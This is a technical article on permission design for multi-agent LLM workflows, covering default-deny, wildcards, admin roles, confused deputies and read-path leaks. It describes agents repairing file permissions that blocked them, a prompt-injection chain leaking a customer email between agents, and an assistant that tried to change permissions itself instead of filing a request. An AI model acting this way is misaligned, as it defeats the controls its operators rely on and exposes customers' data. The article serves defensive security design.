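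Explicit refusals also carry a risk, because the agent learns from them what is blocking it. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted their usual ban on agents changing file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success rate after permission denials rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, because it could repair the permissions itself. That is a good result in a test of fault recovery, but in the refund workflow it would mean that Researcher had granted itself access to the card token. Agents therefore shouldn't be able to edit the policies that restrict them. Zep's service, for example, doesn't let an agent's API key manage policies.

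### How rules combine

Rules can conflict only when a policy contains both grants and denials, as these three do:

1. Allow Writer to read `customer`.
2. Deny every agent `customer.card_token`.
3. Allow Payments to read `customer.card_token`.

The shop wants Payments, but not Writer, to be able to read the token. When Payments requests it, rules 2 and 3 both match. Under deny-overrides, the system refuses the read because of rule 2. Under *allow-overrides*, any matching allow overrides every matching deny, so rule 3 permits the read. Under *first match*, the earliest matching rule decides, so the system refuses the read, but it would permit it if rule 3 came before rule 2.

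| Method | Payments reads the token | Writer reads the token |
|---|---|---|
| What the shop wants | yes | no |
| Deny-overrides | no | no |
| Allow-overrides | yes | yes |
| First match, in the order 1, 2, 3 | no | yes |
| First match, in the order 3, 2, 1 | yes | no |

The shop gets the result it wants only by using first match with the rules in reverse order, and a colleague who later inserts a rule at the top may change that result. Deny-overrides wrongly blocks Payments, but fail-safe defaults favour this kind of mistake. The team can correct it by rewriting rule 2 to name the four agents that should not have the token.

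Joshi and colleagues object that rule order and priority numbers don't express why one rule should win. AgenticRei lets policy writers specify which rule takes precedence over another. Their example is a company that prohibits exports of regulated data but permits them for an agent with a credential from a named compliance authority. The shop could likewise declare that rule 3 takes precedence over rule 2 and settle all other conflicts by deny-overrides, which would give the right result regardless of rule order. However, a denial would no longer be final, so a reviewer who reads rule 2 would also have to look for exceptions to it.

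The default applies only after the system has combined the rules. Let *A* mean that at least one allow matches the request, and *D* that at least one deny does. Under deny-overrides, the decision is

- deny, if *D*
- allow, if *A* and not *D*
- the default, if neither *A* nor *D*

With default-allow, the second and third cases have the same result, so allow rules change nothing. A team could write out all 17 grants and still restrict no one because it left the default on allow.

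### When default-allow makes sense

The clearest advantage of default-allow is compatibility with existing agents. If the five refund agents have always received the whole state, suddenly switching to default-deny breaks any agent whose needs the team hasn't recorded. Default-allow keeps them running while the team finds out what they read. It also suits an early prototype, where a developer may add or rename several properties a day and default-deny would require new grants for each one. As long as the prototype uses only fictional customers, excess grants don't expose any real customer's data.

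For data of low sensitivity, the comparison is one of costs. Suppose that an agent needs a new property with probability *q*, that a missing grant costs *m*, and that an excess grant costs *e*. Allowing by default is then cheaper on average if

*qm* > (1 − *q*)*e*

One agent in five needs the delivery status, so *q* = 0.2 and allowing does less harm if a missing grant is more than four times as harmful as an excess one. That seems likely for a delivery status. No agent needs the bank account, so *q* = 0 and denying always does less harm. But the team chooses the default before it knows which properties will arrive, and exposing a single bank account could do more harm than delaying many delivery statuses. An excess grant also tends to last longer than a missing one, because nothing stops working.

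A team that knows its data can choose a default for each record. A `catalogue` record of product names and list prices could be open to every agent, while `customer` stays closed. The team then has to keep sensitive data out of `catalogue`, since every agent could read it immediately.

The remaining argument for default-allow is that it gives agents fuller context. The MAP-Graph system was more useful without its permission filter, and MetaPermit, which refuses by default, completed far fewer open-ended shopping tasks than an undefended agent. But a team using default-deny can still grant access to data it expects to help, so the argument applies only to data whose usefulness nobody foresaw. Such data matters more for a general assistant than for a workflow with fixed steps.

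### Does strict denial lead to broad grants?

Critics can also argue that default-deny leads to the excess access it is meant to prevent. Each refusal interrupts somebody's work, and an administrator tired of interruptions may grant far more than the agent asked for. If the administrator responds to the missing delivery status by giving Researcher the whole state, Researcher can read 12 properties but needs only 5, so this decision creates 7 excess grants.

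The available evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reported on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. The sponsor appears to be Illumio, which sells software for containing breaches and whose vice president Raghu Nandakumara explains the results in the article. Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when they chose their two main controls for AI, about a quarter picked explicit definitions of what an agent may do, the lowest share for any option. Guardrails built into the AI itself ranked near the top.

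Nandakumara attributes the gap to friction. It is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow, so organisations plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". This describes companies that postpone strict permissions, not those that adopt them and later loosen them. In the same survey, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, which is one way a prototype's default-allow policy can end up in use with real customers.

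Palo Alto Networks' *Preventing AI Agents from Going Rogue* comes closer to the objection. It claims that administrators who are short of time start to approve permissions by default, but the security vendor offers no data for this. Organisations may also misjudge the access they grant. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 94% of the 202 respondents in the Cequence and EMA research were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only about a third of organisations provisioned agents with least privilege.

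None of these sources compares companies that deny by default with those that allow by default, so the size of the effect is unknown. Even a large effect would give little reason to prefer default-allow. After the administrator grants one agent too much access, the other four are still restricted, and the policy contains an entry that a reviewer can find and remove. Under default-allow without denials, all five agents could read the whole state, and the policy would have no such entry.

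The objection is better treated as a reason to make narrow grants easy. Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their eight principles because people apply a protection mechanism correctly only if doing so is routine. When the system refuses Researcher's request, the message to the administrator could include the exact missing grant, ready to approve, so that approving it takes less effort than granting broader access. Nandakumara suggests starting with the agent that can reach the data whose loss would harm the company most, and limiting it to the three or four things it needs to do.

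### Zep's key roles and report-only mode

Zep sets the default on the API key an agent uses to identify itself. A `default_allow` key starts with full read and write access to the project's data, and policies then restrict that access. A `default_deny` key can connect to the service, but every data operation fails until a policy grants access. New keys are `default_allow` unless the administrator chooses otherwise, which keeps the behaviour keys had before the feature existed. Zep recommends `default_deny` for outside integrations, partners and agents with a limited scope, and all five refund agents are in the last group.

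In Zep, a matching deny rule overrides any matching allow rule, and the key's role determines access when no rule matches. If this also holds for individual records, a rule that allows finance data would hide nothing on a `default_allow` key, because records from other departments would match no rule and be allowed by default. Administrators can check a key's access with a dry run before relying on such a rule.

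To move an existing agent to a stricter policy, Zep offers a report-only mode:

1. The administrator attaches the policy to the agent's key and sets the key to `report_only`.
2. The agent works as usual. For each request, Zep logs what the policy would have decided and whether that differs from what happened.
3. The administrator reviews the requests that would have failed or returned less data, and corrects the policy.
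4. The administrator sets the key to `enforce`.

In the refund workflow, the log would list Researcher's reads of `order.delivery_status` as requests the new policy would block, so the team could add the grant before anything broke. But report-only mode protects nothing while it runs, and a trial without an end date can easily become the postponement that Nandakumara describes. The mode can be set on both the key and the policy, and the policy blocks nothing if either is still report-only. Policies created in Zep's dashboard start in this mode.

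Once enforcement is on, Zep returns an error for a forbidden action, but a search simply omits records the agent isn't allowed to see, and a request for one such record returns "not found". The agent can't tell whether the record exists. It also can't tell that its search results are incomplete, and Kaynar and colleagues saw the most fabrication under that condition. Telling the agent in its prompt that searches may omit records would reveal little and might reduce fabrication.

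### Open, private and scoped access in OpenIntent

OpenIntent's *Access Control* describes a system that sets permissions for each *intent*, a piece of work with its own state. The `open` setting gives all agents access, while `private` limits access to the assigned agent. A developer can also list the permitted agents by name, or choose `scoped`, which combines rules for particular agents with a default. These settings apply to a whole intent, so they are coarser than property-level grants.

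The documented example of "scoped" access sets the default to `read`, despite the restrictive name. It also gives an analyst permission to read and write, and an auditor permission to read. If the default applies to every agent without its own rule, as its name suggests, then every agent can read the data. The auditor's rule adds nothing, and the analyst's adds only permission to write. A reviewer who looked only at the list of named agents would wrongly conclude that only those two can read the data.

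OpenIntent also lets agents request access, and a developer can write a function that answers these requests automatically. The sample function approves any request from a trusted agent and refuses write requests from other agents. It approves every read request, with the comment that read access is "generally safe". With this function, any agent can gain read access to a `private` intent by requesting it. This is only sample code, but developers often copy samples. For state that holds card tokens, a safer version would approve only reads on a fixed list and send all other requests to a person.

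## Wildcard grants and admin roles

A single wildcard grant can undo default-deny for one agent. Suppose the refund team has written its 17 exact grants, and Supervisor then fails on an unusual case because it can't read the order history. As a quick fix, a developer replaces Supervisor's four grants with `*`. The other agents keep their limits, but Supervisor can now read the whole state, including anything the shop adds later.

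The `*` is a *wildcard grant*, which covers every property that matches a pattern. An *admin role* has broad or unlimited permissions, and its only rule is often a wildcard grant.

### How a pattern matches

A policy engine usually stores a wildcard such as `customer.*` as text and compares it with the requested path at each read, rather than expanding it into a list of properties when an administrator saves the rule. The grant therefore also covers matching properties added later.

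Let *P*ₜ be the set of properties in the state at time *t*. An agent with a fixed list of grants *G* can read *G* ∩ *P*ₜ, which never grows beyond *G*. An agent with the pattern *w* can read

{*p* ∈ *P*ₜ : *p* matches *w*}

This set grows whenever someone adds a matching property. For `*`, it is *P*ₜ. The default applies only to reads that no rule matches, and `*` matches every read, so a default-deny policy with this grant is default-allow for that agent. When the shop adds `customer.bank_account`, Supervisor can read it from the first run.

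A grant on the whole `customer` record is also a wildcard, although it contains no asterisk.

Patterns that match part of a name are harder to predict. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* gives the example `iam:*AccessKey*`, which covers listing, creating, updating and deleting access keys. In the refund workflow, a developer might give Writer `*_notes` to cover `research_notes`. If the shop later adds `fraud_notes`, Writer can read those too.

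### What one wildcard adds to the refund workflow

With `*`, Supervisor reads 10 properties instead of the 4 it needs. The 6 excess grants cover the ticket text, the customer's name, email address and card token, and the order's total and history. After the shop adds the bank account and the delivery status, Supervisor reads 12 properties and has 8 excess grants, although nobody has edited the policy.

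Each excess grant gives an attacker another way to reach a property. Suppose an attacker compromises each agent independently with probability *p*, and *k* agents can read a certain property. The attacker fails to get it only if all *k* readers stay uncompromised, which has probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability of exposure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The table uses *p* = 2% as an illustration, with the number of readers in brackets.

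| Property | Exact grants | Supervisor has `*` | All five agents have `*` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `customer.email` | 0% (0) | 2.0% (1) | 9.6% (5) |
| `customer.card_token` | 2.0% (1) | 4.0% (2) | 9.6% (5) |
| `ticket.text` | 4.0% (2) | 5.9% (3) | 9.6% (5) |

The wildcard can also raise *p*, because it lets Supervisor read `ticket.text`, where strangers can hide instructions. If agent *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the exposure is 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ), with the product over all readers. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each agent that reads tickets and a 0.5% chance of compromising each of the others. With exact grants, only Payments can read the card token, so the token's exposure is 0.5%. If Supervisor gets `*`, the exposure rises to 1 − 0.995 × 0.95 ≈ 5.5%. A second reader without access to the tickets would raise it only to 1.0%.

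### Why agents may fail together

The formula assumes that each agent is compromised independently of the others. This is doubtful when agents share a model or an input, since the same text may compromise several of them. For example, Intake and Researcher both read the ticket.

In the extreme case, an attacker compromises either all five agents or none. At *p* = 2%, a property then has an exposure of 2% whether it has one reader or five. The formula therefore overstates the exposure of widely readable properties, but each successful attack gives the attacker everything that any agent can read. The attacker still cannot read a property with no readers, such as `customer.email` under the exact policy.

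Agents can also pass an attack on. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes pipelines in which one agent retrieves and summarizes untrusted content, then forwards it to an agent with more privileges. If *p* counts only direct attacks, the formula leaves out this route. Suppose a compromised Researcher passes its instructions to Supervisor half of the time. Supervisor's risk then rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 3.0%. The formula is useful for comparing two policies, but it can't predict how often data will leak.

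### Wildcards in agent products

In cycgraph, `read_keys: ['*']` lets an agent read every key in the workflow's memory except the engine's own keys, which begin with an underscore. The agent would therefore receive `db_credentials` and `api_keys`, which the documentation gives as examples of data that a restricted agent doesn't receive. Renaming the card token to `_card_token` would hide it from Supervisor, but also from Payments, which needs it.

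Zep's `readonly` macro works as a wildcard for every action that doesn't change data. Zep expands it at each request, so it automatically covers new read operations. Administrators have to list write actions individually. A rule that doesn't name particular graphs (Zep's units of stored memory) also covers graphs created later.

A broad rule in Zep cancels a narrower one beside it:

```yaml
- effect: allow
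  actions: [readonly]
  attributes:
    department: [finance]
- effect: allow
  actions: [readonly]
```

The first rule permits reads of finance data, and the second permits reads of everything. Because an agent needs to satisfy only one allow rule, the finance condition no longer restricts anything, even on a key that denies by default. A reviewer who stops after the first rule will think the agent sees only finance data. The same mistake is possible in the refund workflow if a developer adds `*` below Supervisor's four exact grants.

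A starter toolkit for AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, automatically created a role with wildcard access to every agent's memory in the account. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported the problem in November 2025. An attacker who had taken over one agent and knew the identifier of another agent's memory could read or alter that memory. Palo Alto Networks sells products that protect against such risks, but AWS confirmed the central point. It told Unit 42 that these roles should "never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation.

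Such a role becomes more dangerous as the account grows. If each memory should have one reader but 50 agents can read it, the formula gives an exposure of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% instead of 2%.

### How ServiceNow replaced its wildcard rules

ServiceNow sells a platform for automating companies' internal work, such as IT requests. Its access control lists (ACLs) determine who may use a component. According to ServiceNow's *Deny-by-default ACL configuration*, last updated in May 2026, the company introduced five ACL types for AI agents, agentic workflows, skills, flows and flow actions, all of which allowed access by default.

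The permissive default came from wildcard ACLs, which applied to any component without an ACL of its own. Some customers had built agents before the access controls existed, and the wildcards let users keep running them. But the wildcards also let users run any new agent whose developer forgot to write an ACL. These ACLs control who may start an agent, not which properties the agent reads, but a wildcard has the same effect on both.

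ServiceNow's solution keeps the wildcard ACLs but makes them deny. It sets their "Security Attribute" field to `Never` and leaves their type as `Allow If`, which grants access when a condition holds. The check then works as follows:

1. If the agent has its own ACL, that ACL determines access, as before.
2. If it has none, the wildcard ACL applies and denies access.

The platform also has a stricter type, `Deny-Unless`, which no other ACL can override. A wildcard of that type would presumably have blocked agents with proper ACLs as well. Each explicit ACL still works with an `Allow If` rule that never allows access.

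The change applies only to freshly reset instances (an instance is one customer's copy of the platform). Every other instance keeps its permissive wildcards until an administrator replaces them. ServiceNow recommends denying access by default everywhere, and its agent-building tool warns about agents without ACLs. But on instances that still use the wildcards, these warnings are only informational, and the agents still run.

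The limit is understandable, because an automatic switch would have stopped every agent that relied on a wildcard. But the instances the change leaves alone are the ones most likely to contain such agents. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, changed a default in much the same way. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains that two standard roles lost permission to change certain network-routing records in version 1.22 because of a security flaw. Clusters created with version 1.22 or later have the narrower roles, while upgraded clusters keep the old permission.

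An existing system therefore needs a migration as well as a better default. The Kubernetes documentation describes one for clusters with old, permissive policies. The system checks each request against the new policy first. If the new policy refuses the request, the system logs the refusal and lets the old policy decide. Once no new refusals appear in the log, the administrator removes the old policy. The refund team could retire Supervisor's `*` the same way if Supervisor requests properties one at a time. Otherwise, the log would record refusals for the six properties outside its exact grants in every run, whether or not Supervisor used them.

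### What Kubernetes and AWS advise

Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* recommends avoiding wildcards where possible. An add-on can introduce new object types at any time, and a wildcard grants access to them as soon as they exist. The same applies to shared state, because developers add properties to it as the workflow changes.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* lists `*` and `s3:*`, which covers every action on AWS's file storage service, among the common mistakes in agents' permissions. AWS's *iam-policy-no-statements-with-full-access* describes an automated check that fails a policy containing `ec2:*`, which grants every action on AWS's virtual servers, but allows `ec2:Describe*`. AWS accepts the second pattern partly because grouping related actions helps keep policies within their size limit. The check skips policies embedded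 directly in a role and those that AWS maintains, so an account that passes may still have unrestricted wildcards.

AWS's check is lenient toward wildcard grants of read access because its `Describe` actions generally return information. Zep's macro is similarly lenient. This makes sense if the main danger is that an agent deletes or changes something, but it's poor guidance for shared state that contains card tokens. Kubernetes's `view` role can read most objects but not Secrets, which hold credentials that let anyone who reads them act as other accounts.

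"Read-only" access can also expose more than an administrator expects. Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies* describes a built-in "Read only" template for its agent-management platform that includes transcripts and sessions with the full content of conversations. An administrator who wants someone to see only how agents are configured has to write a narrower template.

Redpanda lets a policy refer to a group of actions, such as every `get` action, but refuses to save a permit for a group unless the permit names a resource type. Without a named type, the permit would silently expand whenever a new type adopted the action. Denials are exempt because "a growing deny widens in the safe direction". Property wildcards also cover later additions, so an agent granted `customer.*` can read any customer property added afterward, while a denial of `customer.*` keeps new properties hidden.

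### The confused deputy

An agent can obtain data it has no grant for by asking another agent that has one. This is a *confused deputy* problem, in which a program uses its privileges on behalf of a party that lacks them. N. Hardy described the problem in a 1988 paper on operating systems, and *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) cites that paper in its study of agent frameworks.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives a definition. Let **R** be the set of permitted pairs of reader and resource. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), a confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a resource for a user and

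(user, resource) ∉ **R**, but (agent, resource) ∈ **R**

For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for all salaries, and the agent, which has access for its administrative work, provides them. The definition also applies if the requester is another agent.

In the refund workflow, suppose Supervisor has `*` and can return a case to Researcher with comments. An attack could then work like this:

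1. A fraudster files a ticket about someone else's order, and Researcher follows an instruction hidden in it.
2. Researcher can't read `customer.email`, so it writes in `research_notes`, "Sender not verified. Please confirm the address on file."
3. Supervisor reads the notes and returns the case with the address in its comments.
4. Researcher now has the address and can disclose it.

Every read in this sequence passes its check because Supervisor may read the address and Researcher may read comments addressed to it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this problem as a use that is not intended even though the agent is authorized.

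*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* explains how agents differ from the operating-system programs in which the problem was first found. An agent's decisions depend on its prompt and vary by chance, and the authority behind them may come from several people, agents and services. The attacker's request also arrives in a document or message rather than as an explicit call that a program could check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them, so an agent tends to treat a request from another agent as approved.

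Even a request without malicious intent can lead an agent to exceed its role. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product manager Vivek Vuppala describes a test of his team's assistant, which was supposed to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions itself. A Supervisor could similarly give Researcher an email address to help it finish a case.

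The most reliable remedy is to give the deputy read access to less state. With only its four exact grants, Supervisor can't reveal the address, no matter how convincing the notes are. It could still reveal `draft_reply`, which Researcher has no grant for, so exact grants reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

A system can also check the requester's permissions. In one of its security posts, AWS recommends passing the user's authorization through the agent, so that the services behind it return only what that user may see. For a request between agents, if *G*ᵣ is the requester's set of grants and *G*ₛ the deputy's, the deputy should answer using only

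*G*ᵣ ∩ *G*ₛ

If Supervisor has `*` and answers Researcher, the intersection of their read grants contains Researcher's own four properties, so Supervisor can't share anything from the state that Researcher couldn't read directly. If Supervisor has its exact grants instead, the intersection contains only `goal`.

This rule is too strict for Supervisor's normal work, because nobody can review a draft by reading only `goal`. The system therefore needs to separate reviewing from answering. Supervisor can review the case with its own view, and the engine can start a fresh context with the intersection to answer Researcher. If both happen in one context, the address is already in the prompt by the time the check runs.

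### The case for broad roles

Most of the good reasons for an admin role don't require an agent with unlimited reads. In another security post, AWS tells developers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. On that assumption, the risk from an admin agent depends on everything it can read, including data it was instructed to ignore.

An engineer debugging a failed refund doesn't know in advance which property caused the problem. That justifies letting the engineer see the whole state, but not letting Supervisor see it in every run. A debugging agent can often work from a copy that replaces each value with its type and length, such as "string, 8 characters" for the card token. This copy reveals missing or malformed values, but not an incorrect amount. To investigate an incorrect amount, the team can reproduce the failure with a fictional customer.

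**Recovery.** If the workflow crashes after Payments has returned the money, the complete state has to be restored so that the shop doesn't pay twice. An ordinary function can do this without putting any property into a prompt. It should have a wildcard grant because it needs every property, including future ones. With a fixed list, the backup would leave out `customer.bank_account`, and nobody would notice until the shop needed it. The function still needs protection against bugs and stolen credentials, but it doesn't follow instructions written in a ticket.

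To choose the next step, an orchestrator needs to check whether a draft exists, but it doesn't need to read the draft. A small function can give it a list such as "research done, decision approved, reply missing", and the engine can give each agent its own view.

The remaining argument for broad grants is convenience. According to Kubernetes, they are easier to administer than fine-grained ones. For Supervisor, the saving is small because one wildcard replaces only four grants. With the wildcard, the team also loses the refusal that would have revealed Supervisor's missing order history.

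### Alternatives to a permanent wildcard

The table compares policies for Supervisor before and after the shop adds the bank account and the delivery status to the refund state. All denials in the table override grants.

| Supervisor's policy | Reads at first | Excess | Reads later | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow `*` | 10 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Allow `*`, deny `customer.card_token` | 9 | 5 | 11 | 7 |
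| Allow `*`, deny `customer.*` | 7 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| List generated from `*` at deployment | 10 | 6 | 10 until approval | 6 |
| Four exact grants | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

**Generated lists.** A team can keep writing patterns but have a script expand them before each deployment. The script reads the state's schema, replaces `*` with the names of all matching properties, and compares the result with the last approved list. Adding the bank account would produce this difference:

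```diff
  customer.card_token
+ customer.bank_account
```

Deployment stops until someone approves the new line. This keeps access from growing unnoticed, but it doesn't remove the original six excess grants, and a reviewer may approve changes without much thought. It also misses properties that agents create during a run, which aren't in the schema. The enforcement point should refuse those until they appear on an approved list.

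In Kubernetes, an administrator can label a new set of permissions so that the system adds it to a standard role such as `view`. The role can then grow without a wildcard, because someone has to choose each addition.

Denials that override `*` are a quick way to protect known sensitive data while leaving a broad role in place. Denying only the card token leaves the bank account unprotected. Denying `customer.*` protects both, but it doesn't cover a new record such as `payout`. Reducing Supervisor to its four needed properties with single-property rules would take six denials, compared with four exact grants.

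Some systems can't use this method at all. Kubernetes permissions only add up, and its role system has no denials. It also has a group called `system:masters` whose members bypass every permission check. As Kubernetes warns, removing a member's role assignments doesn't limit that member's access. Many applications contain a small version of this group:

```python
if agent.role == "admin":
    return state   # no rule applies, including denials
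```

An admin role should go through the same enforcement point as other roles. Otherwise, an administrator can write a deny rule that has no effect on the agent it was meant to restrict.

A *permission boundary* is stronger than a list of denials. It sets the most that a role may do, and AWS recommends one for every agent because it holds even if someone changes the agent's policy. An agent with grants *G* and boundary *B* receives *G* ∩ *B*. If *B* contains the four properties Supervisor needs, a developer can replace its grants with `*` and Supervisor still receives only those four. It will still fail on the case that needs the order history, but the developer then has to ask whoever controls the boundary for that one property.

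Time-limited elevation gives an agent extra access only when a case requires it. AWS recommends temporary credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes and extra permissions that end automatically when the operation does. If Supervisor needs the card token in 1 of 100 runs and *p* = 2%, replacing its permanent grant with a temporary one reduces the chance that a run exposes the token through Supervisor from 2% to 0.02%.

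That calculation assumes that attacks and elevations are unrelated. A fraudster who can write a ticket strange enough to trigger an elevation can make them coincide, so something other than the ticket has to justify the extra access. The grant should also name the property and the case, because a temporary `*` still exposes everything while it lasts. Vuppala recommends authorizing one action on one resource and, for risky requests, requiring a confirmation that the agent can't produce itself, such as a passkey.

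Temporary access can become permanent if no one removes it. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns that teams often expand an agent's permissions after an access error without asking whether the agent should have made the request. It also says that annual reviews, which many companies use for employees, are too slow for agents whose tools and prompts change often.

**Separating policy from data.** Many admin roles combine permission to read everything with permission to change who reads what. An agent with both can restore any access the team removes.

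By default, Kubernetes lets users create or assign a role only if they already have all the permissions in it. This prevents them from giving themselves more permissions, but it also means that anyone who assigns a powerful role must have the same power. The `bind` permission lets a user assign a role without having its permissions, and an administrator can limit it to named roles. The refund engine could use it to assign `payer` without being able to read the card token.

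The exception also needs to limit who can receive roles. Kubernetes lists `bind` among its escalation risks because holders can assign roles with rights they don't have, and the permission itself doesn't stop them from assigning those roles to their own accounts.

Agents that run on a language model shouldn't have permission to create credentials or change access. Redpanda has a built-in denial that stops every agent from creating credentials or changing API keys, even if another policy grants that permission. In Vuppala's design, a separate service changes access after a person has approved the request, and the agent never sees that service's credential. The service reads the approved account and access level from the recorded request, so the agent can't widen the grant by describing it differently.

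## Checking every path by which state can be read

Even if the refund team removed every wildcard and kept only its 17 exact grants, it could still leak the card token, because a policy controls only the reads that pass through an enforcement point. *Complete mediation*, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, requires the system to check every access, so if agents can read the same property in eight ways, it must check all eight.

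Let *R*ₑ(*a*) be the set of properties that agent *a* can obtain by read path *e*. In total, the agent can read

*R*(*a*) = ⋃ₑ *R*ₑ(*a*)

An agent *a* stays within its grants *G*ₐ only if *R*ₑ(*a*) ⊆ *G*ₐ for every path *e*, where *R*ₑ(*a*) is the state it can read through that path. One unfiltered path can therefore expose state outside the grants, even if seven others are filtered perfectly. Margalit and colleagues set the same requirement for shared memory, then found that their own service, MemClaw, didn't meet it.

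### Eight ways to read the refund state

| Read path | What it delivers | How data can get past the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | One record, by its identifier | The code checks who may use the service but not who may read this record |
| Search | Records that match a query | The ranking considers only similarity |
| Listing | All keys or records that fit a pattern | The code checks the request but not each item |
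| Change notifications | New values, sent to subscribers | Nobody checks what the subscriber may read |
| Caches | A saved answer to an earlier request | Writer gets the answer saved for Payments |
| Saved checkpoints | The state as it was before an interruption | The checkpoint holds all ten properties |
| Logs and traces | Inputs and outputs of each step | The log has its own, looser access rules |
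| Prompt assembly | The text that the model receives | A template takes values from the unfiltered state |

Agents can read one entry on Polymathera's blackboard, a batch of entries or all entries whose keys match a pattern, and the default access policy allows everything. Every write also triggers an event containing the new value and, for an update, the previous one. The documented event filters select by key, event type or the agent that made the change, but none checks what the subscriber may read. Without a separate check, Intake could subscribe to all events and receive the card token, and if the customer changed cards, it would have both the old and new tokens.

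Caches can leak state in a less obvious way. Suppose the engine saves each filtered view under the ticket number alone. If Payments reads ticket 4471 first and Writer then asks for the same ticket, the cache returns Payments' view, which includes the card token. The engine should save each view under both the agent and the ticket number, and delete saved views when the policy changes.

Logs often contain more than any one agent may read. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP02 Implement workflow orchestration security controls* recommends recording every state transition with its input and output data, which helps investigators reconstruct an attack. In the refund workflow, this log would record the card token each time Payments runs. A debugging agent with access to the log could read the token without a grant for it. The team can remove sensitive values before writing the log, or treat access to the log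 as a read grant for everything in it.

Prompt assembly comes last, so a check there can catch some mistakes on the other paths. But the check runs on finished text instead of properties, and can only search for values supplied in advance.

### Why an instruction in the prompt isn't a check

An instruction in the prompt can't prevent a read, because the model already has the data. It can only influence what the model does with the data, and models differ widely in how well they resist misuse. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 recent models on eight attacks adapted from a published collection of agent incidents. It ran each attack five times on each model and counted a single dangerous tool call as a failure. Refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100% among the 14 models that completed all eight attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half.

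One model, Fable 5, refused in all 40 runs. If the runs are independent, its failure rate could still be as high as about 7% (at 95% confidence).

In another experiment, Kodathala hid an instruction to send data out in the middle of a harmless log. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused when the log was about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long, but obeyed at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000 tokens. These experiments concern tool calls, but a read policy that relies on a model's obedience has the same weakness. A check in code avoids it because the result doesn't depend on the length of the text.

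### The MemClaw study

MemClaw, which PyPI now lists as Caura, stores memories for many organisations. Each organisation is a *tenant*, and its agents belong to groups called *fleets*. According to MemClaw's *Governed memory*, a memory can be visible to its author, to the author's fleet or across fleets, and the default is the author's fleet. These scopes are too coarse for the refund workflow, whose five agents would probably form one fleet, but the study's method works for scopes of any size.

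Margalit and colleagues ran their tests on the live service in May 2026 and published the study in June. Their test program, ArgusFleet, created 4 fleets of 6 agents in one tenant. One agent in each fleet wrote two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself alone. Each secret contained a unique marker, called a *canary*, that made it easy to recognise. All 24 agents then tried to find all 8 secrets, which makes 24 × 8 = 192 probes:

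| Secrets | Permitted readers | Forbidden readers in the same fleet | Forbidden readers in other fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 fleet secrets | 24 | 0 | 72 |
| 4 private secrets | 4 | 20 | 72 |

Of the 192 probes, 28 should therefore succeed and 164 should fail. The study measures two kinds of error:

- leak rate = forbidden reads that succeeded ÷ all forbidden reads
- miss rate = permitted reads that failed ÷ all permitted reads

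Both are necessary, because a service that refuses everything has no leaks and one that returns everything has no misses.

| Path | Leaks | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup by identifier | 164 of 164 (100%) | 0 of 28 |
| Search | 72 of 164 (43.9%) | 4 of 28 (14.3%) |

The first row doesn't show a violation by itself, although it looks like a total failure, because ArgusFleet made all these requests with a tenant key, a credential that covers the whole organisation and doesn't identify an agent. MemClaw had no way to identify which of the 24 agents was supposed to be asking, and the holder of a tenant key is entitled to every row in the tenant. The result shows how much anyone with such a key can read.

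To test the access rules themselves, the researchers gave agents their own keys. In MemClaw, an agent needs trust level 2 to read another fleet's memories. An agent with level 1 was still able to read a row from another fleet by requesting its identifier. The gateway correctly identified the agent, but the lookup code checked only whether the row belonged to the same tenant. This was a real violation of the access rules and an example of the confused deputy problem.

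The company fixed the lookup the next day. In a new test with agents' own keys, 0 of 36 forbidden reads and 36 of 36 permitted reads across fleets succeeded. A result of 0 of 36 is compatible with a leak rate of up to 9.6%. But an access check usually fails for a whole type of request, not at random, so testing more types of request would add more confidence than repeating the same ones.

### Why did one search test leak and the other not?

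In a separate experiment, an agent stored 40 facts for its fleet, and two agents from other fleets searched for each of them. None of the 80 searches found the stored fact. The paper doesn't reconcile this result with the first experiment, in which search returned 72 of 164 forbidden secrets.

Differences in what the experiments tested explain at most part of the gap. The 164 forbidden probes include 20 by agents in the same fleet as a private secret, while the 80 include only probes by agents from other fleets. Even if all 20 leaked, at least 52 of the 72 leaks crossed between fleets. Ranking is also unlikely to explain the gap. Search returns at most 20 results, so an agent can miss a fact that ranks too low, but agents in the writer's own fleet found the same facts in 117 of 120 attempts.

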